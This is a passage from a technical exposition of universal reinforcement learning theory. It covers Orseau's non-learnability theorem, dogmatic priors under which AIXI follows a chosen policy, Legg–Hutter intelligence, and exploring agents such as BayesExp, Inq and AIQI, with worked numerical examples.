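With γ = 0.9, the same 1,000 steps carry practically all of the remaining weight at any age, so the argument fails. The earlier agent also had a fixed horizon, and it stayed with the safe arm forever even though its two bandits are ergodic processes with a single state. If its horizon had grown, a single test of the second arm would have put a shrinking share of the remaining reward at risk while its chance of success stayed at 5%, and the agent would eventually have made one.

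### Orseau's theorem

The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the condition of the self-optimising theorem. Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI can fail in this class, and he extended the result in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike states Orseau's theorem for any class that contains all computable environments. For every Bayes-optimal agent over such a class, there is an environment in the class and a step t₀ such that, with probability 1, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is exactly 1/2 at every step from t₀ on.

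A gap that stays at 1/2 rules out all four versions of asymptotic optimality. The theorem assumes that the discount function is computable. Its only assumptions about the prior are that every environment in the class has a positive weight and that these weights change only through Bayes' rule.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". At some point the agent estimates that its current way of acting is good enough that no further experiment is worthwhile. If the environment changes after that, the agent does not find out.

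### A worked example with a delayed payoff

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small class of deterministic environments and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment ν_i, action 1 gives a reward of 0 before step i and 1 from step i onward, with steps numbered from 0. In ν_∞, action 1 always gives 0. The prior weight of ν_∞ is 1/2, and that of ν_i is 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)), so ν_0 has weight 1/4, ν_1 has 1/12 and ν_2 has 1/24.

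At first the agent has good reason to experiment. If it tries action 1 at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a permanent reward of 1. Otherwise it loses one reward and can go back to action 0, for a value of 0.45. The expected value of trying is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying.

Each failed test makes the next one less attractive. A reward of 0 at step s rules out every environment in which the payoff begins at step s or earlier. The environments with a later payoff have a combined prior weight of 1/(2(s+2)), while ν_∞ keeps its 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that action 1 will ever pay is now

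[1/(2(s+2))] / [1/2 + 1/(2(s+2))] = 1/(s+3).

If this probability is p, then a plan that includes another test is worth at most p + 0.45(1 − p) at the time of that test, by the same calculation as for the untried arm in the first section, since at best the test reveals the payoff whenever there is one. This bound is below 0.5 whenever p is below 1/11.

| Step of the latest failed test | Probability that action 1 ever pays | Upper bound on the value of testing again |
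|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.588 |
| 7 | 1/10 | 0.505 |
| 8 | 1/11 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 1/12 | 0.496 |
| 100 | 1/103 | 0.455 |

Cohen and colleagues work out only the case of step 100. A calculation from their example gives a general threshold of step 9. If a test fails at that step or later, the agent never tests again.

They do not look for the Bayes-optimal policy, but one can calculate it by working backwards from the threshold. The agent plays action 0 at step 0, because waiting one step raises the chance of a successful test from 1/4 to 1/3. It tests action 1 at step 1 and, if that fails, again at step 7. After a second failure, the probability that action 1 ever becomes rewarding is 1/10, but this may not happen for a long time. The agent therefore waits until step 106 to test again, when the probability that action 1 is already rewarding is 0.092, slightly above 1/11. If the third test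 fails too, the probability that action 1 ever becomes rewarding drops to 1/109, and the agent plays action 0 forever.

This policy has an expected value of 0.633 at step 0, the highest any policy can reach under this prior. In ν_∞ the agent ends up acting optimally. But if the payoff begins at step 107 or later, the agent receives 1/2 at every step from then on when it could have had 1, so its gap stays at exactly 1/2 forever. The prior probability of such a late payoff is 1/216, or about 0.5%. A more patient agent would test for longer (with γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1/101 instead of 1/11), but it would also stop eventually.

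Other policies do better in the limit. An agent that tests action 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stays with it once it yields reward, is weakly optimal in every environment of this class. If it instead tests at random, with probability 1/t at step t, it is strongly optimal. Both agents find the reward no matter how late it begins, and in ν_∞ their tests become rare enough to meet the definitions of weak and strong optimality, respectively.

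So the Bayes-optimal agent is not optimal in this class, even though the class has a strongly optimal policy. The self-optimising theorem does not apply because its condition fails along the agent's own history. After three failed tests and a long run of action 0, the history is the same in ν_∞ and ν_107. The best continuation is to play action 0 forever in ν_∞ and action 1 forever in ν_107, so no policy can be close to optimal in both. Even the agent with random tests would do poorly in ν_107 if it took over at this point. At step 1,000, its chance of testing within the next ten steps is about 1%, so its value would be close to 1/2 instead of 1.

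### Why a different prior does not help

In the class of all computable environments, the agent considers many more possibilities, and some of them might give it a reason to keep experimenting. Orseau's theorem shows that in some environments they do not. Leike's proof of the theorem uses an environment μ in which experiments become longer and longer.

In μ, the safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action starts a detour during which every reward is 0, whatever the agent does. A detour that starts at step t lasts until at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight is left. With γ = 0.9, a detour lasts 66 steps if it starts at step 1,000 and 132 steps if it starts at step 1,000,000. The proof needs a computable discount function to determine the length of the detour.

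Suppose the agent is in μ and its prior gives μ a weight of 0.01. Since μ is deterministic and is the true environment, it predicts every observation correctly, and its weight never falls below 0.01. Playing the safe action forever is worth 1/2 in μ, so the agent always values this policy at no less than 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, even if it expects the policy to earn nothing in any other environment.

Suppose the agent made infinitely many detours. At the start of a detour at step t, its true value is at most 1/t, because nearly all of the weight falls on rewards of 0. As the first section explained, a Bayesian agent's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so at the start of some late detour the estimate is below 0.005. But the agent always chooses the policy with the highest estimate, and the safe action alone guarantees 0.005, so the estimate can't be below 0.005. The agent therefore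 makes only finitely many detours.

The rest of the proof resembles the impossibility proofs for deterministic agents. Some environment is identical to μ through the last detour, and from then on gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the other action. The agent never takes that action again, so it receives 1/2 forever and has a gap of 1/2. If the weight of μ were one in a billion instead of 0.01, the agent might make many more detours, but there would still be a last one.

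The theorem shows that every Bayes-optimal agent fails in some environment, but not that it fails often. In the delayed-payoff class, the agent failed only in environments it had considered very unlikely. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that a universal prior does not always confine failures to such environments. It also reaches a negative conclusion about whether AIXI is optimal in some other sense. Hutter had written in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal.

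### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI's Pareto optimality means little because, as the previous section mentioned, every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. To see why, suppose some rival to the policy that always plays up does at least as well in every environment and better in one. The rival must act differently after some history. Suppose both policies play up at the first two steps and the rival plays down at step 3.

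We can construct an environment that produces the same observations and rewards as before during the first two steps, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent plays up at step 3 and 0 forever otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the rewards from step 3 onward carry 81% of the weight, so the rival's value is 0.81 lower than that of the policy that always plays up. This contradicts the assumption that the rival does at least as well in every environment.

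Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because, for any rival, each policy has one in which it does better. A buddy environment is computable even when the policy is not, because the environment's program has to store only one finite history and one action. Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies, for which the environment rewards an action that the policy takes with higher probability than the rival does.

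Restricting the class to simpler environments may not make Pareto optimality useful. An environment of this kind needs only finitely many hidden states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial in many classes much smaller than the class of computable environments. Pareto optimality separates good policies from bad ones only if the class lacks such environments, whose one unusual feature is that a single action can decide all future rewards.

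### A prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen policy

AIXI's prior is universal, so it gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight, but it may give some far more weight than others. Leike and Hutter use this freedom to construct a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI follows almost any policy one chooses.

The construction starts from a computable policy π, an ordinary universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε. It adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

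ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The weights sum to less than 1, which the theory allows for this class. The new prior is still universal because ξ contributes a positive weight for every environment.

If ε = 0.01, the weight on ν starts at 100 times the weight on ξ. While the agent follows π, both environments assign the same probabilities to observations and rewards, so the ratio never changes. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.9901 and 0.0099. Deviating is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most about 0.0099 overall. The agent therefore strictly prefers to follow π as long as doing so is worth more than 0.01 in ξ.

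The theorem requires that π be computable and that its expected value stay above ε. If that value falls too low, the agent loses little by deviating from π and may do so. But ε can be arbitrarily small, so π can be a very poor policy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A program that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior copies the program and does worse than chance. In a bandit problem, such a prior can make AIXI keep pulling any arm whose expected reward is above zero.

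Experience does not correct the prior, because the agent would have to deviate from its policy to learn that the bad outcome it expects would not occur. This is a major difference between acting and predicting, since a universal predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly. On a computable sequence, its number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. Changing the programming language changes program lengths, and therefore this bound, by at most a constant, but no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

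The construction relies on an environment where deviating can permanently lower the agent's reward. None of the ergodic Markov decision processes described above has this property. If the prior covers only these processes and the horizon grows, the Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly optimal whatever weights the prior gives them.

### Can one exclude the bad priors?

A dogmatic prior corresponds to a reference machine (the universal Turing machine behind AIXI's prior) on which the threatening environment has a very short program. Leike and Hutter say such a machine should be considered unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how likely one machine is to simulate another, but no such distribution exists.

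A simpler idea is to require that programs for an ordinary machine need only a short translation to run on the new one, and vice versa. With ε = 0.01, a dogmatic machine can run any program of the ordinary machine with only 7 bits added. In the other direction, the length of the translation depends mainly on the length of the program for π. The requirement would therefore exclude dogmatic machines built on complicated policies, but it might still admit one built on a simple policy such as "always do nothing". It would also require choosing the ordinary machine first, which is the original problem.

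One of two other, more specialised constructions in this work is the "indifference prior", which applies to an agent that maximises reward over only its first m steps. Its machine reads the first m bits of every program as a key that determines, for each step, whether to swap the agent's two actions. All keys are equally likely, so the agent's actions make no difference to what happens during those m steps, and every policy is Bayes-optimal. The machine has to be tailored to the agent's lifetime, and the result fails if the agent has a longer lifetime.

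Leike adds a "Gödel prior" aimed at AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl runs a program only if it can formally prove that the program does not overstate the value it will achieve. Leike constructs a machine for which standard arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove this for any program. AIXItl then has no program to run and never acts.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on the reference machine

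Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V_ν^π,

where the values are those at the first step. This is the value of π in the Bayesian mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is "balanced Pareto optimal", which amounts to the same thing.

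The ranking can reverse if the priors differ. Suppose that AIXI, with some ordinary prior, plays "up" at step 1. A second universal prior puts weight 0.999 on an environment in which playing "up" at step 1 leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. It spreads the remaining 0.001 over all environments in proportion to the first prior. Under the second prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

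Leike and Hutter also derive two results from the dogmatic prior. AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores close to the minimum on the ordinary measure, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible under some universal prior.

They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine, although it may still serve as a "gold standard". The priors in these examples are all artificial, so the examples don't show that AIXI would behave foolishly on a machine chosen without any special purpose. But anyone who claims mathematically that AIXI is the most intelligent agent has to specify the machine, and there is currently no principled way to choose one.

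### In defence of Bayes-optimal agents

The abstract of Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* describes AIXI's suboptimal behaviour as "still the most rational one". The delayed-payoff example shows why one might think so. After the test at step 106 fails, the agent estimates that another test is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. Someone who knew that the payoff had begun at step 107 would advise it to test again, but the agent has no evidence of this. To be asymptotically optimal, it would have to keep running experiments that it expects to be worth less than the safe action.

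In that example, each such experiment loses the agent one reward of 1/2. Other experiments might lose it everything. Cohen and colleagues observe that AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which they think seems reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle such a question. Leike and Hutter concede that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent, similarly has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

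The strength of this defence depends on the prior. An agent with a dogmatic prior also acts optimally by its own beliefs when it declines to explore because the risk seems too high, but its estimate of that risk comes from an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine. If the prior instead matched a well-informed person's beliefs about the dangers and rewards of an experiment, that person would have good reason to accept the agent's decision to stop exploring.

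Participants in a LessWrong forum discussion, *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, disagree about whether any prior deserves this trust. One suggests that even if no prior is correct for everyone, there may be a "right prior for me" that designers could somehow extract and build into an agent. This would answer the objection that the prior is arbitrary, but it gives up the idea that AIXI needs no knowledge beyond a programming language. Orseau's theorem would also apply, since an agent with a carefully chosen prior would still stop exploring in some environments.

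The defence shows that an agent can be rational without being asymptotically optimal, but it doesn't support Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal. Leike argues that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues described Universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. That description is compatible with these results if "endpoint" means the highest average value under a given prior, but not if it means an agent that eventually acts optimally in every computable environment.

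## Adding exploration to reach weak and strong optimality

AIXI stops exploring because it experiments only when it expects doing so to increase its reward. To become asymptotically optimal, an agent needs another reason to explore. It can explore on a random schedule, seek information for its own sake, or assume the best about whatever it hasn't tried. The choice determines whether the agent is weakly or strongly optimal, and in which environments.

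### Random bursts

The weakly optimal agent that Lattimore and Hutter constructed in 2011 keeps a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. It acts optimally for the first environment on the list that is consistent with its history so far. At step t it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t, during which it chooses every action by a fair coin toss. A burst lasts about log t steps, which (with natural logarithms) is 7 steps at step 1,000 and 14 at step 1,000,000.

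The agent needs bursts of exploration in environments such as those where three downs in a row unlock a hidden reward. As explained earlier, an agent that explores in single steps with probability 1/t eventually stops making such runs. But a burst of seven coin tosses contains three downs in a row with probability 47/128, or about 37%, and the agent keeps starting new bursts forever.

Lattimore and Hutter say that bursts are required for optimality. Strictly, an agent that decided separately at each step whether to explore, with the more slowly fading probability 1/log t, would also keep producing exploration runs of every fixed length. But around step one million, it would still explore on 7% of its steps, compared with about 0.0014% for bursts.

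In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts, which last about 100 steps in total. Each burst also lowers the agent's value shortly before it begins, because the random schedule is set in advance. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, this affects up to 44 steps before each burst, so on average fewer than 1,000 of the first million steps are affected. Lattimore and Hutter use a cruder count to prove that the share of affected steps goes to 0. By their bound, the bursts affect fewer than 41,000 of the first 2^30 steps on average, so the probability that they affect more than a tenth of those steps is below 0.04%. These probabilities shrink fast enough as the number of steps grows that their sum is finite, so with probability 1 the share exceeds a tenth only finitely often. The same holds for any other fraction.

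The agent also explores enough to learn what it needs. It drops an environment only after a wrong prediction, and the true environment never makes one. If the true environment is 500th on the list, the agent changes its model at most 499 times. The final model ν may still be wrong about things the agent never sees. Suppose ν's best policy stays clearly worse than the true optimum for a lasting share of the time. At such moments ν must be wrong about where the better actions lead, because otherwise its own best policy would be just as good. An agent that took the better actions for one horizon would therefore see ν make a wrong prediction. Exploration bursts start at infinitely many of these moments, and each has the same small chance of choosing those actions, so with probability 1 some burst eventually does. The agent then drops ν, which contradicts the assumption that ν was its final model.

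The same argument shows how slow this learning can be. For a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps, and bursts reach that length only after billions of steps. Each burst of that length has about one chance in 4 million of containing the right 22 actions. The agent starts, on average, one burst each time its age grows by a factor of 2.7, so 4 million bursts would typically require its age to grow by a factor of about 2.7 to the power of 4 million, which is far longer than any physical agent could run.

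The agent is not strongly optimal. In the environment where up gives 1/2 and down gives 0, a burst that begins at step 1,000,000 lowers the agent's value by 0.19, and later bursts lower it by almost 1/4. The proof also covers only deterministic environments, because observations may never conclusively rule out a wrong hypothesis about a random environment.

### Exploring when there is something to learn

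Lattimore and Hutter expected that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it had a similar exploration component. Lattimore introduced such an agent, BayesExp, in 2013. It usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but during bursts of exploration it follows the policy from which it learns the most.

BayesExp measures what an agent learns by its information gain, which is the drop in the entropy of the agent's weights on the environments. This entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely environments and about 10 bits for 1,000. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), BayesExp compares the highest expected information gain it could achieve with a threshold ε_t that shrinks to 0. If the gain is above the threshold, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for H_t(ε_t) steps, one effective horizon.

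The agent that never left its safe arm gave a weight of 0.05 to the environment where the second arm gives a reward of 1, so its weights have an entropy of 0.286 bits. Pulling the safe arm gives it no information, but one pull of the second arm would reveal which environment it is in, so the expected information gain of that pull is all 0.286 bits. If the threshold ε_t is 1/√t, it falls below this gain at step 13, and BayesExp pulls the second arm. It then stays in exploration mode for 13 steps, although the first pull has already revealed the environment.

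How long may the horizon be? An agent whose prior has finite entropy cannot expect to gain more information over its lifetime than that entropy. If each burst has an expected gain of at least ε_t, then by step t the agent can expect to have made roughly (entropy)/ε_t bursts at most. Each lasts up to H_t(ε_t) steps, so the share of time spent exploring tends to 0 if

H_t(ε_t)/(t · ε_t) → 0.

This is the same condition that Leike used for his limit-computable weakly optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, ε_t = 1/√t and a prior entropy of 10 bits, the bound looks like this:

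| Step t | Threshold ε_t | Length of a burst | Most bursts to expect | Largest share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 66 | 10,000 | 66% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 88 | 100,000 | 8.8% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | 110 | 1,000,000 | 1.1% |

With the discount function 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age or faster, and no choice of thresholds satisfies the condition.

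Unlike random bursts, BayesExp doesn't need luck to carry out a long experiment, and it also works in random environments, where it never has to rule anything out completely. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combines a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one and gives a finite-time guarantee by bounding the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short. The bound is minimax, so no other algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, and the agent does better in easier environments.

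Information gain doesn't measure how useful information is for getting reward, so an agent that seeks only information will study a pattern on the wall as readily as a source of reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure that takes reward into account. It is roughly how far the agent's beliefs are from determining the value of the policies that might be optimal. An agent learns to act optimally if and only if this quantity tends to 0. This condition requires exactly as much exploration as the task needs, while information gain tending to 0 can require more.

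Once BayesExp starts exploring, it continues for a whole horizon. Its value can therefore drop sharply at the start of every exploration phase, even after it has run for a long time, so the argument for weak optimality does not extend to strong optimality.

### Acting on the most favourable hypothesis

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that does not use scheduled exploration. For a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent picks the environment in which it could achieve the highest value among those that still fit its history. It acts optimally for that environment until a prediction fails, then picks again.

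After finitely many steps, this optimistic agent acts exactly optimally at every step. Its predictions can fail only finitely many times because the class is finite. After the last failure, the agent receives exactly the value it predicts, which is at least the true optimum because the true environment is still among the candidates. In the example with the safe arm, the agent tries the second arm immediately, whatever its prior, and loses at most one reward.

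This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for deterministic agents, whose proof needs an environment for every possible time T. The optimist can fail when the class is infinite, as the delayed-payoff environments show. If the payoff of action 1 can begin only at step 10, 100 or 1,000, or never, the optimist tests action 1 at those three steps and loses at most three rewards. But if the payoff can begin at any step, the most favourable hypothesis is always that it begins now. The optimist plays action 1, gets 0, and then assumes the payoff begins at the next step. If the payoff never comes, the optimist earns 0 forever, when action 0 would have earned it 1/2 at each step. The Bayes-optimal agent, which did badly in this class because it gave up too soon, would have earned the 1/2 in this case.

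Finite classes also allow an error bound. On the scale from 0 to 1, the optimist's gap exceeds ε at no more than

|M| · ln(1/ε)/(1−γ)

steps, where |M| is the number of environments. Only the steps within one horizon before a failed prediction can be bad, and each failure removes an environment. With 1,000 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 46,000 steps. It grows in proportion to the size of the class, however, and 20 unknown yes-or-no features already make a million environments, for which the bound is 48 million steps.

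In random environments, a single observation may not be enough to rule out a hypothesis. The optimist then discards an environment when the probability that environment gave to the history falls below a fraction z of the probability given by the best-fitting environment. In the example of the two bandits with swapped payout rates, each pull doubles or halves the ratio of the two probabilities. With z = 0.00001, the optimist discards a bandit once the results favoring the other bandit outnumber those favoring it by 17.

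An unlucky run of observations may make the optimistic agent discard the true environment, but Sunehag and Hutter show that this happens with probability at most z(|M|−1), which is about 1% for 1,000 environments and z = 0.00001. If the true environment is never discarded, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to 0. The designer can therefore make the probability of strong asymptotic optimality as close to 1 as they like, but not equal to 1.

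The optimist's guarantee extends to compact classes, in which, for any tolerance, there is a finite selection of environments such that every environment in the class is within that tolerance of one of them. The Markov decision processes with a given number of states are an example. If a fixed tolerance is enough, a designer can run the optimist on such a selection. To get below every tolerance eventually, the agent needs a margin of error around its surviving hypotheses that shrinks to 0 while still containing the true environment. The guarantee then holds with the same probability as the margin continuing to contain that environment. The class of all computable environments is not compact. For example, any two of the delayed-payoff environments are as far apart as possible, because playing action 1 forever tells them apart with certainty.

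### Inq, a strongly optimal agent

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues achieved strong optimality in all computable environments, including random ones, with an agent named Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq combines BayesExp's information-seeking exploration with random exploration that becomes less likely over time.

Inq considers expeditions of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan for m steps that has the highest expected information gain, and Inq may be anywhere from 0 to m−1 steps into one. At each step it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

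min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant and the gain is the one expected at the expedition's start. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Since an m-step expedition has m possible starting points, all expeditions of that length together have a probability of at most 1/(m(m+1)). This is 1/2 for m = 1, 1/6 for m = 2 and 1/12 for m = 3, and the sum over all lengths is 1.

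Inq must draw an m-step expedition m times in a row to complete it. For three steps, the chance can be as low as (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000, even when there is much to learn. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent that committed to long expeditions would plummet infinitely often.

In the delayed-payoff example, the Bayes-optimal agent stopped testing for good when its third test failed at step 106. Suppose Inq took over there, with η = 1. Another test can be informative because the payoff may have begun since the last one. At step 200 the probability of that is 0.43%, which gives a test an expected information gain of 0.028 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). Inq then tests with a probability of about 2.8% through one-step expeditions alone. This probability rises the longer Inq goes without testing, up to 5.2%. If a test fails at step 10,000, the probability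 afterwards rises only to 0.1%, so tests become rare but never stop.

The proof of strong optimality starts from a finite limit on the total information the agent can expect to gain. Cohen and colleagues give an environment ν the prior weight 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), up to a constant factor, instead of AIXI's 2^(−K(ν)). The small ε makes the entropy of the prior finite, and this entropy bounds the expected information gain.

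Suppose Inq follows the best m-step expedition with probability ρ at each step, and the expedition's expected gain is V. Inq completes it with probability at least ρ^m, so on average it gains at least ρ^m · V. Because ρ is at most ηV, this is at least ρ^(m+1)/η. The gains have a finite total, so the sum of all the ρ^(m+1) over Inq's lifetime must be finite too. More precisely, its expected value is at most

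m · η · (entropy of the prior)/w(μ),

where dividing by the prior weight of the true environment converts an expectation under the agent's beliefs into one under the truth. It follows that ρ tends to 0 with probability 1.

With 1,000 equally likely environments and η = 1, the bound for m = 1 is about 6,900. On average, the probability of a one-step expedition can therefore exceed 0.1 at no more than 690,000 steps. For three-step expeditions and a threshold of 0.01, the limit is two trillion steps. The theorem guarantees that exploration fades, but these limits are too large to be useful for predicting when.

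The probability of each kind of expedition tends to 0, and so does their total. The cap keeps the combined probability of expeditions longer than 99 steps to at most 1% at any time. There are only finitely many kinds of shorter expedition, so their combined probability tends to 0. The same reasoning works for any other percentage.

Since the cap for a given length is fixed, ρ can tend to 0 only if the expected information gain does. The agent then expects to learn almost nothing from even the most informative m-step plan. A plan's expected information gain is the average difference between the candidate environments' predictions of its outcome and the mixture's, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. If the true environment's weight stays above some positive number, its predictions must therefore be close to the mixture's. For instance, if a plan has an expected gain of 0.0001 and the true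 environment has a weight of 0.01, then the mixture's probability for any outcome of the plan is off by at most 0.1.

The true environment keeps such a weight because the inverse of its weight stays the same on average from one step to the next. In the two-bandit example, the true bandit starts at weight 1/2, with inverse 2. When the agent pulls arm 1, the weight rises to 2/3 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/3 with probability 1/3. The inverse is then 1.5 or 3, and its average is 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 3 = 2. A nonnegative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the weight can't tend to 0.

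Inq's predictions therefore become accurate for every plan of m steps, including plans it doesn't carry out. An ordinary Bayesian agent has this guarantee only for its own policy. If m is large enough, the rewards after step m contribute little to the discounted value. With γ = 0.9, for example, the steps after the first 44 carry at most 1% of the total weight. Inq then estimates the values of the optimal policy and its own Bayes-optimal plan almost correctly, so it picks a plan that is almost as good as the optimum. Because it nearly always follows that plan, the gap between its value and the optimal value tends to 0.

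The last step requires a single m that works at every age, so the horizon must be bounded. For example, if the error in a k-step forecast at step t were k/t, it would tend to 0 for any fixed k, but an agent whose horizon always equaled its age would have an error of 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues left open whether Inq, or a modified version of it, is strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. The exploration formula also has no term for the harm an expedition might do.

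### AIQI, an agent without a model of its environment

All of these agents keep hypotheses about how their environment works. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the system learns directly which actions lead to high reward. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which they describe as the first model-free agent with an optimality proof for general environments.

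AIQI predicts its return, the discounted reward over the next H steps, from its history and each possible next action. It rounds returns to one of M levels so that it can treat them as symbols in a sequence and predict them with a Bayesian mixture of predictors. The return for a given step becomes known only H steps later, so AIQI divides its steps among N separate mixtures, each of which predicts the return at every Nth step. AIQI acts at random with a fixed probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

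The guarantee is an approximate form of strong optimality. For any ε > 0, suitable parameters ensure that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays below every number greater than ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires τ of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 levels, a return over 66 steps and at least 104 mixtures. Acting at random at one step in a thousand generally prevents the gap from reaching 0, but the loss can be tiny. It is 0.00025 when up gives 1/2 and down gives 0.

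The proof relies on constant exploration. AIQI's predictions become accurate for the way it actually behaves, and exploration gives every short sequence of actions a fixed positive probability. With two actions and τ = 0.001, any particular pair of actions has a probability of at least 1 in 4 million. AIQI's predictions about short deviations must therefore become accurate too. AIQI then chooses actions that are nearly the best, given how it will act afterwards. Its gap at one step is at most the small error in this choice plus γ times the expected gap at the next step along a suitable course of action. Kim and Lee apply this inequality repeatedly until, after 39 steps, the remaining gap is multiplied by 0.9^39, or 1.6%, and the small errors add up to less than the rest of the tolerance.

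The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that each mixture includes the predictor that is correct for AIQI's own returns. This is harder to satisfy than the assumption that Inq's class contains the true environment, because AIQI's returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions. The correct predictor therefore describes an agent that uses the mixture containing that predictor. Kim and Lee point to a known solution based on reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about random programs, including programs that consult the device. They also extend the result beyond geometric discounting, but only to discount functions that shrink at least as fast as geometric ones, so the horizon is still bounded.

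Hutter's self-optimising theorem, which applies to a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over from another policy's history, has no counterpart for AIQI. Kim and Lee construct a task in which a high reward requires action 1 at every step of an episode, and a different first action guarantees a low reward. If the earlier policy usually starts with action 1 and then makes a mistake, AIQI learns from the history that starting with action 1 leads to poor rewards, so it avoids the best course.

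The same proof applies to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts both its own behaviour and its environment's, if it also acts at random at a fixed rate. Kim and Lee say the original optimality proof for Self-AIXI relied on unjustified assumptions.

### Tests in small worlds

Aslanides and colleagues tested simplified versions of some of these agents in mazes on a 10×10 grid, where the agent observes only whether there are walls next to it. One tile dispenses a reward of 100 with probability 0.75, ordinary moves give a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. They averaged results over 50 runs with γ = 0.99, and the agents planned 6 steps ahead using 600 samples from a random search.

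The approximation of AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a separate 20×20 example, it had explored much of the maze but settled for a poor dispenser without finding the better one. An agent that sought only information came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440. Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it for a while, did worse than AIXI, even though Leike and colleagues proved a guarantee for it that AIXI lacks. It often drew an environment whose dispenser was more than 6 steps away, too far for its planner to reach. It came closer to AIXI when it planned 10 steps ahead and had a time limit of 100 milliseconds per action instead of a fixed number of samples. Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp but report no results for it.

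Cohen and colleagues made that comparison in 2019, using the same software and settings on 10×10 and 20×20 grids, with η = 1. On the smaller grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On the larger one, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. They suggest the same explanation, that Thompson sampling acts at random when it draws a dispenser out of the planner's reach, while the other two always have a reason to visit new tiles. They conclude that inquisitiveness is a practical and effective way to explore when the class of environments is manageable.

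The results support this for searching a maze, but they can't show the advantage of strong optimality over weak. That difference concerns an infinite future, and Inq did no better than BayesExp in either grid. The mazes also lack a rule that can change at any time, which is what makes other agents fail in theory. With γ = 0.99, the first 6 steps account for only 5.9% of the discount weight, so a 6-step planner differs greatly from the agent in the theorem, which considers expeditions of every length.

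Kim and Lee's tests of AIQI have similar limits. They compared a computable version of AIQI with an approximation of AIXI on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a simplified poker game and a 4×4 grid, with 8 runs each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, mainly because it does not plan ahead, but the AIXI approximation can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The tested version of AIQI sorted returns into only 9 or 13 levels, and its exploration rate started at 0.999 and decayed towards 0.01. It also set N equal to H, which removes the extra steps that the proof uses to cover deviations from the agent's usual behaviour.

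## Thompson sampling over a countable class of environments

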